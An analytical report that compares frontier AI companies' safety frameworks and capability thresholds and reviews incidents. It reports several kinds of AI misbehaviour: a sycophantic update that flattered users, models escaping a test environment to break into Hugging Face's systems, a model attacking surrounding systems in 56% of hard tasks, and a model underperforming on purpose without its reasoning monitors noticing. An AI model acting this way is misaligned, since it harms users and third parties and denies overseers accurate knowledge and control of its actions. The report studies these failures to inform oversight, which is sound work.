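OpenAI gives two reasons for leaving persuasion outside its framework's capability thresholds: it doesn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm, and many of the related problems need solutions from society as a whole. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company relies instead on rules for how its models should behave, restrictions on using them for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including covert influence operations. OpenAI also said it would keep studying how persuasive its models are.

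Critics thought the change underestimated the danger of persuasion. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings, told Goldman and Kahn that it ignored context, since persuasion might be far more dangerous to children or to people in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organization that combats AI-manipulated media, called it a mistake when models were becoming more persuasive. A safety researcher from outside OpenAI defended the decision, arguing that persuasion is a vaguer danger than a weapon and hard to test for before release. Persuasion also has good uses. Researchers at Cornell and MIT found that conversations with chatbots could lead people to question conspiracy theories.

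The defence is reasonable for election propaganda, where a company can look for and close suspicious accounts, but weaker when a model changes what its ordinary users believe, because there is no suspicious account to find. Such a change might also be harder to reverse than OpenAI's criteria suggest, since people don't usually want help giving up their beliefs.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seems to worry about this. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), recorded six months after the framework changed, he said that most people who think about AI safety fear either a bad person using AI or a misaligned AI seizing control. He was more afraid of a third possibility, that "the AI models accidentally take over the world", and thought it got very little attention. He suggested that if everyone talks to one model, and it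 keeps learning from the world, it might subtly convince people of something without anyone intending it. The interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, replied that in his experience people are quite hard to persuade.

Altman's first two possibilities are the two routes to harm in OpenAI's framework, but the framework doesn't cover the third. The third would be difficult to test for, because the effect might be too small to see in any one conversation and appear only across hundreds of millions of them. It also isn't instantaneous. Altman, who heads the company, says he thinks about this danger "a lot", so this is a clear case of a decision-maker noticing a risk that fits no threshold. His remark in an interview doesn't show whether noticing it led to any work.

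In September 2025, Google DeepMind announced that it was adding a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework (Flynn, King and Dragan, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, 2025). A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, likely causing severe harm. The company had developed a new set of tests for this threshold, some involving human participants, according to Axios (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

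Google DeepMind and OpenAI reason similarly about manipulation but made different decisions. Google DeepMind also thinks that manipulation does harm relatively slowly and that society can defend itself. It treats these as reasons against very costly security for such a model, whereas OpenAI treated the need for a response from society as a reason to deal with persuasion outside its framework. Google DeepMind calls its threshold exploratory and expects that it may change substantially. Keeping an exploratory threshold seems the better way to handle a poorly understood danger, because it makes somebody responsible for learning more. But the threshold covers only misuse, so Altman's accidental version falls outside Google DeepMind's framework as well.

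### Where the line goes

OpenAI's framework now has two levels, High and Critical, for each danger it tracks. A High model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and a Critical model could create an unprecedented route to such harm.

| Danger | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | helps someone with basic training make a known threat | helps an expert develop a new and highly dangerous one, or makes one without human help |
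| Cybersecurity | automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems unaided, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
| AI self-improvement | helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer would have in 2024 | fully automates AI research |

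OpenAI's first framework also had low and medium levels, which the company dropped because they didn't affect what its staff did. This is a fair reason if the purpose of a level is to trigger a duty. But lower levels can still show outsiders that a model is getting closer to a level that does.

In April 2026 Google DeepMind added a lower tier for some dangers, which Flynn and colleagues explained as a way to spot less extreme risks sooner. A model reaches one of the new levels, for stealth, when its situational awareness and ability to evade basic oversight are good enough that the company cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. The company must then assess the risk periodically, including the risk from internal use.

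Companies can use separate scales and still disagree about where the thresholds on any one scale should be. All three set thresholds for AI that does AI research, but at different levels.

| Company and threshold | What a model has to do to reach it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical | be a superhuman research agent, or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
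| Google DeepMind, acceleration | make AI progress substantially faster than it has been historically |
| Google DeepMind, automation | do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost |
| Anthropic | be able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or plausibly be the reason that AI progress has doubled in speed and looks set to accelerate further |

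A model that doubled the pace of progress in AI research could cross Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of the fivefold acceleration in OpenAI's. Google DeepMind would have to decide whether that was "substantially" faster. An official who heard that one company's model had reached its threshold for automated research therefore couldn't tell whether a rival's model had reached an equivalent point. People have the same difficulty with AGI, on a larger scale.

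OpenAI's time-based test may also come too late. The framework gives the example of a generation of models that takes four weeks to develop. If this pace had to last three months to meet the test, OpenAI would have built about three generations by then. OpenAI calls the test a lagging indicator and expects a superhuman research agent to be the earlier sign, but recognizing such an agent is harder than measuring elapsed time.

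Anthropic has revised its capability thresholds as it learned more. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the company cannot yet say in much detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold.

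### Tests that don't settle the question

In February 2026, after more than two years of using capability thresholds, Anthropic reported that the thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Models clearly approached a threshold, but the company often could not tell whether they had passed it.

Anthropic's main example was biology. Its models passed most of the tests the company could run quickly, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing didn't show that the risk was high either, since making a weapon takes more than answering questions. Anthropic therefore supported a large trial in a laboratory. The results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

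A quick test of biological knowledge becomes less informative as more harmless models pass it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that testers think there is a 30% chance that a new model could really help someone make a weapon, and that 99% of models able to do so would pass the test. If only 5% of harmless models pass, a pass raises the chance from 30% to 89%. Once harmless models have improved and 80% of them pass, a pass raises it only to 35%. A fail would still lower the chance to about 2%, but by then few models fail.

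A careful company can still act when it is unsure whether a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic did so when it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. OpenAI did something similar with Astra, which later became its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level and was pausing internal work with Astra that didn't meet new security requirements.

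Ambiguity does more damage outside the company. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would let it show other developers and governments strong evidence and persuade them to act. A company that is unsure whether a threshold has been crossed has a much weaker case. By this account, the thresholds directed Anthropic's own attention more effectively than that of other developers and governments.

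Hacking ability seems easier to judge than biological ability, because a computer can confirm within minutes that an attack works, while nobody would check a recipe for a biological weapon by making the weapon. In less than a month, OpenAI went from being unable to rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level to concluding that it had. Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. While working on that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also watched it break out of a well-protected browser and run commands on the computer.

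The frameworks also exempt some releases from full testing. OpenAI tests a new release only if it has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards don't cover, and Google DeepMind may skip a full assessment of a later version that has no meaningful new abilities. Both rules save effort, but they are based on the assumption that danger comes mainly from new abilities. In Vaid's experiments, cheating spread among agents that all used the same model, so comparing that model with its predecessor would have revealed little. OpenAI's framework does cover systems of agents that substantially advance what AI can do, as well as changes in how people can use an existing model, but even in those cases OpenAI tests for the dangers on its list.

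### What happens at the threshold

OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches the High threshold. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. An internal group of senior staff reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, notes that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers safeguards against a misaligned model. A model that reaches High for self-improvement needs only stronger security against theft.

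The critique also points out that OpenAI had not specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities. In the framework, OpenAI said only that it would halt further development until it had worked out suitable standards, and that it expected to update the document before any model reached that level. Astra reached it before the update was made. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) said the company needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the framework, which it still had to revise.

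By then OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It isolated risky work from the internet and required automated monitoring of every use of Astra with tools, which added about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work. It resumed the large run on 28 August, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release on 3 September. The threshold was only part of the reason for these measures, because OpenAI was also responding to the Hugging Face incident, but it did make the company slow down and spend money. It did not ensure that the company had decided on the safeguards beforehand, which is supposed to be the advantage of an if-then commitment.

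Competition can weaken the duty further. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided it says so publicly, judges that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and still protects its model better than the rival does. Google DeepMind likewise considers what other public models can do, since releasing one more may add little risk. But if ten companies release similar models, each can truthfully say that its own added little risk, while no framework covers the combined risk of all ten.

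Anthropic gave this problem as a reason for rewriting its policy in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. GovAI notes that the original version committed the company to pausing if it couldn't meet its own requirements. Anthropic now argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. It also doubts that any company could meet the highest security standards by itself. The research organization RAND had called the standard for stopping the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

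The new policy keeps the thresholds but attaches two lists to each. One contains what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and the other contains what it thinks the whole industry should do. For automated research, the industry list calls for a strong argument that not even a company's chief executive could use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own list includes ambitious security research, keeping logs of all critical AI development, and having an AI system search those logs for signs of trouble. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry list unilaterally, though it has promised to follow it in some cases where it is confident that its competitors are doing the same.

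The policy has also moved away from organizing future requirements by numbered AI Safety Levels. It now recommends that a developer whose model passes a threshold make a strong case that the model is safe. This is more flexible, and it avoids having to define Level 4 or Level 5 requirements years in advance. But people can more easily disagree about whether an argument is strong than about whether a company has installed a particular safeguard.

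A company can pause releases even when no capability threshold requires it. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the aim was to ensure that safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development. His stated concern was speed, which a scale of abilities doesn't measure.

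### What the law counts as a covered risk

Laws could fill the gaps in companies' safety frameworks by covering other risks or requiring companies to look for new ones. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do little of either. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, goes further in both respects.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
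|---|---|---|---|
| Term | catastrophic risk | catastrophic risk | systemic risk |
| Size of harm | more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident | as in California | significant effect on the EU market, through wide reach or through harm to health, safety, security, rights or society |
| Kinds of harm | expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; unsupervised cyberattacks and certain serious crimes; AI that evades control | as in California | the same kinds of weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, plus any others the developer finds |
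| Must developers search for unlisted risks? | no | no | yes |

New York's legislature first passed a bill whose definition started at 100 deaths or serious injuries. Later amendments matched the definition to California's.

The two states set a much lower threshold than OpenAI does. A cyberattack that caused $50 billion of property damage would be catastrophic under California's definition but would fall short of the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Anthropic also uses "catastrophic" more strictly than California does, for harms such as threats to humanity's existence or the destabilization of global systems, and it addresses the legal definition in separate documents.

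The state laws are narrower in another respect, because they count only harm from a single incident. If a chatbot with a billion users led one in 200,000 of them to injure themselves seriously, 5,000 people would be hurt, a hundred times the number in California's definition. But each injury would be a separate incident, so neither state law would treat this as a catastrophic risk. Gradual disempowerment is excluded for the same reason. Both laws require large developers to publish how they assess the catastrophic risks that the law defines, but a company can comply fully without considering whether there are others.

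The EU Code requires developers to assess four named risks in every case. They must also list other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and decide which of them are systemic. Speed, irreversibility, and compounding or cascading effects count towards treating a risk as systemic, but none is required. An accumulative risk could therefore qualify.

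The Code seems to have had some effect on the dispute over persuasion. In May 2026, thirteen months after removing persuasion from its main framework, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026). The new framework covers the Code's four named risks: cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. California's law doesn't list manipulation, so the Code is the most likely reason OpenAI included it.

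But the duty to search has limits. The developer does the searching, and a company has little to gain from finding a risk that it must then assess and reduce. A systemic risk must also be specific to the abilities of the most capable models. If thousands of people made bad decisions because they trusted a mediocre model too much, the Code might not count that as a systemic risk.

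## Recent AI incidents and what the thresholds caught or missed

Four recent episodes at OpenAI show how its thresholds have worked. Two concern ChatGPT's effect on the people who use it, one is an accident during testing, and one involves a model that OpenAI slowed down because it might have reached a threshold. For each, the questions are whether people already knew about the risk, whether OpenAI's safety framework tracked it, who noticed the trouble first, and, if they noticed late, whether the cause was OpenAI's way of classifying risks or something else. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI and dates from after the events.

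### The flattering update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks an update went through. Automated tests covered mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. Experienced staff also talked to the model. Safety tests mostly covered harm a malicious user could do, though some covered questions about suicide and health. OpenAI also checked potentially frontier models for dangers such as bioweapons. Finally, a small number of ordinary users tried the update.

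None of these tests measured sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk for a while, and researchers at the company were studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the pre-release checks. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their unease against good scores and satisfied users and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

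The users' approval was less reassuring than it looked, because the trial measured it with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had added a reward based on the same kind of ratings when training ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI thinks that this reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The preference for agreeable answers therefore helped cause the sycophancy and also helped the update pass the trial.

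OpenAI had removed persuasion from its framework nine days before the release began, but that probably made no difference, because the update's fault was agreeing with people rather than changing their minds. The framework also covers a minor update only if it brings an unexpectedly large gain in ability, and a model doesn't need new abilities to flatter people.

OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk, so the classification doesn't seem to have hidden it from them. It had more effect on what could stop a release. A tester who suspected that a model could help make a bioweapon had a formal procedure to rely on, but no such procedure covered a tester's dislike of the model's manner. OpenAI did have tests for hallucination and deception, but it used them more to track progress than to block releases. Commercial interest may also have played a part, because user approval is valuable to a company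 that sells a chatbot. OpenAI didn't mention this in its explanation.

Afterwards OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and said it would treat behavioural problems, including those of personality and reliability, as reasons to block a release even when it could not measure them precisely. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early.

### Emotional reliance

OpenAI also learned from the April update that people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen less of even a year earlier. An existing model can become more dangerous when people use it differently or when more people use it.

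OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. The concern is attachment that comes at the expense of their relationships, obligations or well-being. About 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With the 500 million weekly users that OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported in the spring of 2025, these shares would amount to about 750,000 and 350,000 people a week.

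| Weekly users | Heightened attachment (0.15%) | Possible psychosis or mania (0.07%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,500 | 700 |
| 100 million | 150,000 | 70,000 |
| 500 million | 750,000 | 350,000 |
| 1 billion | 1.5 million | 700,000 |

If the shares of users affected stay constant, a harm that a clinic might manage when the model has a million users affects as many people as live in a large city when it has a billion. No scale of ability would show this change, because the model is the same in every row.

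eMarketer's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* refers to "potentially millions" of emotionally reliant users. That is a little high for a single week, since two million would require about 1.3 billion weekly users. It could be right over a year, if different people show these signs in different weeks.

The true number could also be much lower, because detecting anything so rare produces false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 0.06% of users are over-attached, and a detector finds 80% of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag about 0.15% of users, and only about a third of those would be real cases. Among 500 million users, the detector would flag about 750,000 people, when 300,000 were actually over-attached. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and warns that its estimates may change materially. The estimates also don't show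 that ChatGPT made anyone ill, because some people in any large population are in distress.

Emotional reliance fits level 1 of OpenAI's five levels, but the safety framework had no threshold for it. It develops slowly, is hard to attribute to one model and would not easily meet the framework's definition of severe harm. Officials could also lose interest in a level 1 risk once everyone is talking about agents, although nothing in this episode shows that any did.

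In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance, and mental health emergencies other than suicide, to the standard safety tests for future models. On a set of deliberately difficult conversations about reliance, the August version of GPT-5 scored 0.507 and the October version scored 0.976, or about 95% fewer failures by OpenAI's own automated standard. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found 42% fewer undesirable answers. They judged a different set of conversations and did not always agree with one another, but their figure is probably the safer guide to how much the answers improved.

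By September 2026, emotional reliance was also one of six subjects in dedicated tests for users under 18. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the new model did better than its predecessor on all six.

Even a long test conversation is a poor substitute for months of daily use. OpenAI has worked on helping ChatGPT recognize risks that become clear only over time, but it began with self-harm and harm to others. To find out whether users are withdrawing from their friends, someone would have to follow the users as well as the model's answers.

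### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, several OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. They were taking a test of hacking ability and looking for its answers, so the harm occurred while OpenAI was measuring the ability that made it possible.

OpenAI knew about this kind of risk. In its April 2025 framework, it warned that a model able to get around isolation and monitoring could undermine the company's efforts to control every other risk. Between August and November 2025, its models' scores on one type of hacking challenge rose from 27% to 76%. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* then said the company was planning as though each new model could reach the High level for cybersecurity.

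One of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached High. The main cause was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and its formal rating is less clear. On 7 August OpenAI described its previous models in general as High, not Critical.

For a High rating in cybersecurity, OpenAI's framework requires three things:

- strong security controls;
- safeguards against misuse before the company releases the model;
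- safeguards against misalignment before it uses the model internally on a large scale.

This list does not clearly cover a test, which is not a release and may not count as large-scale internal use. The wording had already caused a dispute in February 2026, when a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing a model rated High without the misalignment safeguards (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said the group had misread the framework but conceded that the text was "ambiguous".

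The framework also gave OpenAI a reason to turn off safeguards during testing. It calls for testing dangerous abilities on a version of the model that almost never refuses, because a determined attacker might find a way past the refusals. This is sensible, since testers learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to try. OpenAI (2026) confirmed that it had deliberately left its deployment safeguards off during the test. But its monitors for dangerous behaviour were not running on these tests either, and measuring a model's full ability doesn't require turning off monitoring.

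Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that in late May a team at OpenAI saw agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. When OpenAI opened a security investigation on 5 July, the people leading it did not understand the significance of what their colleagues had seen.

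Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, and the company connected the two events the next day. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. The estimate was made in hindsight, but it suggests that OpenAI had most of the tools it needed and had not applied them to the test.

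*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI adds that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, mainly its largest training runs and internal use of its best models. It had considered a test of a research model less risky.

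Arizona made a similar assumption when it asked little of companies whose self-driving cars still had a person inside. In both cases, strict rules applied only from a later stage than the one where the harm occurred. This is the best argument that classification contributed to the accident. But OpenAI's staff had received an alert and decided to carry on, and no change to the thresholds would have prevented that decision. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI considered the incident as much a failure of alignment as of security.

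Axios notes that Anthropic and Meta later said their own models had also hacked real systems during tests before release, so carelessness at OpenAI can't be the whole explanation.

OpenAI said in August that it must extend its approach beyond the current framework. It plans to combine its safeguards for training and deployment and to take more account of the environments in which models operate. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) points out that most of the framework dates from 2023. In the meantime, OpenAI requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools during trial-and-error training or testing. This is another capability threshold, but it now applies while the model is still in the laboratory.

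Staff can also find problems before release without a threshold. The day before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a different model, built for long tasks, that had failed in new ways during limited internal use. The company's existing tests had missed these failures. Staff noticed them, paused access to the model and wrote new tests based on them before restoring access.

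### Astra and the threshold that worked

Astra is the best evidence for thresholds. OpenAI's own testers were the first to notice that it might be Critical for cybersecurity, before the model had caused any known harm.

The Hugging Face incident explains part of the slowdown. Afterward, OpenAI stopped its best models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research systems until it had safer arrangements. But some measures, such as monitoring all work in which Astra used tools, applied because of the model's possible rating. OpenAI also had to check Astra's alignment before using the model internally.

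When OpenAI released Astra, it limited the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. Constantin wrote in August, in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk*, that the slowdown might be the first by a leading laboratory over what its own AI could do. Anthropic's early use of stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 is a partial precedent, as are the steps OpenAI took in June 2025 when its models approached the High level for biology. No comparable accident prompted either company's decision, so thresholds can evidently lead to safeguards without one.

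OpenAI used what it had learned from Hugging Face to write a new test. It gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to in 56% of cases, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but OpenAI warns that a model may behave better when it recognizes a test, and that not failing a test doesn't show a model is reliable elsewhere.

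Threshold ratings depend on models showing what they can do in tests, and Astra made this harder to check. OpenAI's monitors read a model's written reasoning, and Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes there. When testers instructed it to do badly on purpose, it could do so without the monitors detecting it. OpenAI has no evidence that Astra hid its abilities in ordinary tests, but it may be harder to confirm that a model is showing its full abilities as models become more capable.

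### Thresholds, haste or weak security?

| Episode | Was the risk known? | Did a threshold cover it? | Who noticed first? | What delayed a response? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering update | Yes | No | Expert testers, vaguely | OpenAI trusted test scores and users' approval |
| Emotional reliance | Yes, by April 2025 | No | Unclear, though OpenAI's researchers were already studying it | It was not part of the standard tests until October 2025 |
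| Hugging Face | Yes | Yes, but its duties during tests were unclear | An OpenAI team saw early signs; Hugging Face found the break-in | Missing monitors, and warnings that staff misjudged or did not pass on |
| Astra | Yes | Yes | OpenAI's testers | Very little |

Emotional reliance and the flattering update give the critics of stages the most support. Neither harm had a threshold, and OpenAI did not include either in its standard tests until after the April release. But people at the company knew about both. They had no rule that required anyone to measure the harm or allowed it to block a release. Thresholds may therefore affect which worries carry authority more than which worries people have. If so, telling staff that their list is incomplete would do little for those who already know it.

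Commercial pressure is a serious rival explanation for these two episodes. A company that trains and tests its product partly on users' approval will tend to make a product that pleases them, whatever its safety framework covers. It is impossible to tell from OpenAI's accounts how much this mattered, since a company has little reason to disclose it. The evidence of haste is clearer, because the testers' doubts about the April update could have justified another week of testing and OpenAI chose not to wait.

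Weak security and poor communication explain most of the Hugging Face incident. A company with no thresholds might have run fewer tests of this kind but would still have wanted to know how well its models could hack. With the same monitoring gaps and the same response to early warnings, it could easily have had the same accident.

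## Do other ways of describing AI progress bring more risks to notice?

People at OpenAI knew about flattery and emotional reliance before the company tested for either, but no rule required anyone to measure them. So an alternative to stage narratives has to get someone to notice a risk and give that person a reason to act. Since no experiment has compared what officials notice under different accounts of AI progress, the evidence for each alternative is indirect, and some of it is weak.

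| Alternative | What it can show | Main cost | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile of abilities | strengths and gaps that a single level conceals | many tests, repeated for every model | scores for two older models |
| How well a model predicts text | how fast general ability is growing | companies must reveal commercial secrets | two companies' figures for their own models |
| Regular risk reports | how a company reasons about danger | staff time, and in one case a firmer promise | expert opinion |
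| Risks listed job by job | harms from ordinary use | thousands of entries to sort | ratings by small groups of workers |
| Incident reports | harms that have already happened | someone usually has to suffer first | long use in medicine |
| Imagining a failure in advance | causes that nobody has listed | an hour or two of staff time | experiments on explaining events |

### Ten scores instead of one

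*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores AI systems on ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of test results. It uses tests designed for people and adapted for AI. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, and a total of 100 means that a system matches a well-educated adult.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
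|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving memories accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

OpenAI has since released several stronger models, but these scores still show what a profile adds to a total. The total more than doubled, yet three of the ten scores didn't change. An official who saw only the totals might have wrongly assumed that GPT-5 was better at remembering a case from one week to the next.

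Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total score can mislead. A system with 90 points overall but none for storing memories would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. They also point out that people work around such gaps, for instance by giving a model long documents every time they use it, and that these workarounds make a system look more general than it is.

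However, a profile can show only the abilities that somebody chose to score, and none of these ten is hacking or designing a virus. Hendrycks and colleagues define "cyberwarfare AI" and "pandemic AI" separately from AGI. An official worried about automated hacking would learn more from OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold than from all ten scores.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* adds a doubt about whether a test written for people measures the same thing in a machine. A person who can repeat a long list of words probably has a good memory in general, but a model might repeat the list and still forget the user's name the next day.

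### A limit on how well AI predicts text

OpenAI has proposed the opposite approach, with one number for general ability. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a very large body of text. Its log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, measures how badly it predicts text that it has not seen:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Here *N* is the number of tokens, and each *p* is the probability the model gave the token that came next. A lower log-perplexity is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a log-perplexity of 0.69.

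In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should use this number to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear between about 0.70 and 0.68. Under this proposal, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross one until people could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a stated milestone.

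Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman backed the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

Unlike a list of dangers, the proposed limit on general ability could reduce risks that nobody has named, provided they come from greater ability. Pachocki admits to not knowing what the next abilities will be and says that developers may not be testing for them, but the limit would still slow their arrival.

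The number also shows speed, which stage names don't. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.70 to 0.68 would take about 11 months at the old rate and less than seven weeks at the new one. The change of pace might be partly an artefact, since OpenAI measured log-perplexity on a small amount of its own code.

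But the number leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. Companies then use reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and gets a reward for doing well. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although almost three years separate them. An official who watched only this number would have thought that little was happening.

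Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, made the same objection on the company's behalf in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and published its loss figures. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the numbers behind his objection. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

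Kaplan also thinks the limit would be easy to evade, because a company could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. If companies could not do more pretraining, they would probably do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Kaplan also replied that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways of training models.

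Even honest companies would struggle to compare their numbers. Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, notes that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the sum of the logarithms is −700 for each. If one company counts 1,000 tokens in the passage and the other counts 1,250, the first model scores 0.70 and the second scores 0.56, which seems far closer to a limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this, but companies would also have to use the same test passages and keep them out of their training data.

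Kaplan proposes tracking three more things alongside loss: a model's overall ability after training, its ability to escape monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. In effect, this is a short profile of measures chosen for their relevance to danger rather than to a theory of the human mind. It looks more useful than perplexity alone, but it still wouldn't measure people's dependence on chatbots.

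### Reports that a company must keep writing

Anthropic has promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Under Anthropic's current policy, each report covers all the models it has released and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier ones did. It must explain:

- how the company decides which catastrophic risks to assess;
- what tests and other evidence show about each model's abilities and behaviour;
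- which safeguards are in place and how well they work;
- how much risk remains, from each threat and overall;
- whether the benefits justify that risk, and why;
- which safeguards have changed since the last report, and which safety goals the company missed.

The explanation of how Anthropic chooses what to assess is the most valuable part of a Risk Report for noticing omitted risks. Readers who know the criteria can work out which risks are excluded and object. Anthropic must also acknowledge when it thinks a model's risk is high in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. But a Risk Report covers only catastrophic risks, so emotional reliance would not normally appear in one.

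Anthropic introduced these reports in the same revision that dropped its commitment to pause if it could not make a model safe enough. The two GovAI analysts disliked the exchange at first but later came to view it more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and thought an honest account of its limits was better than a promise it would not keep. They also valued the coverage of internal models, which can be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses them.

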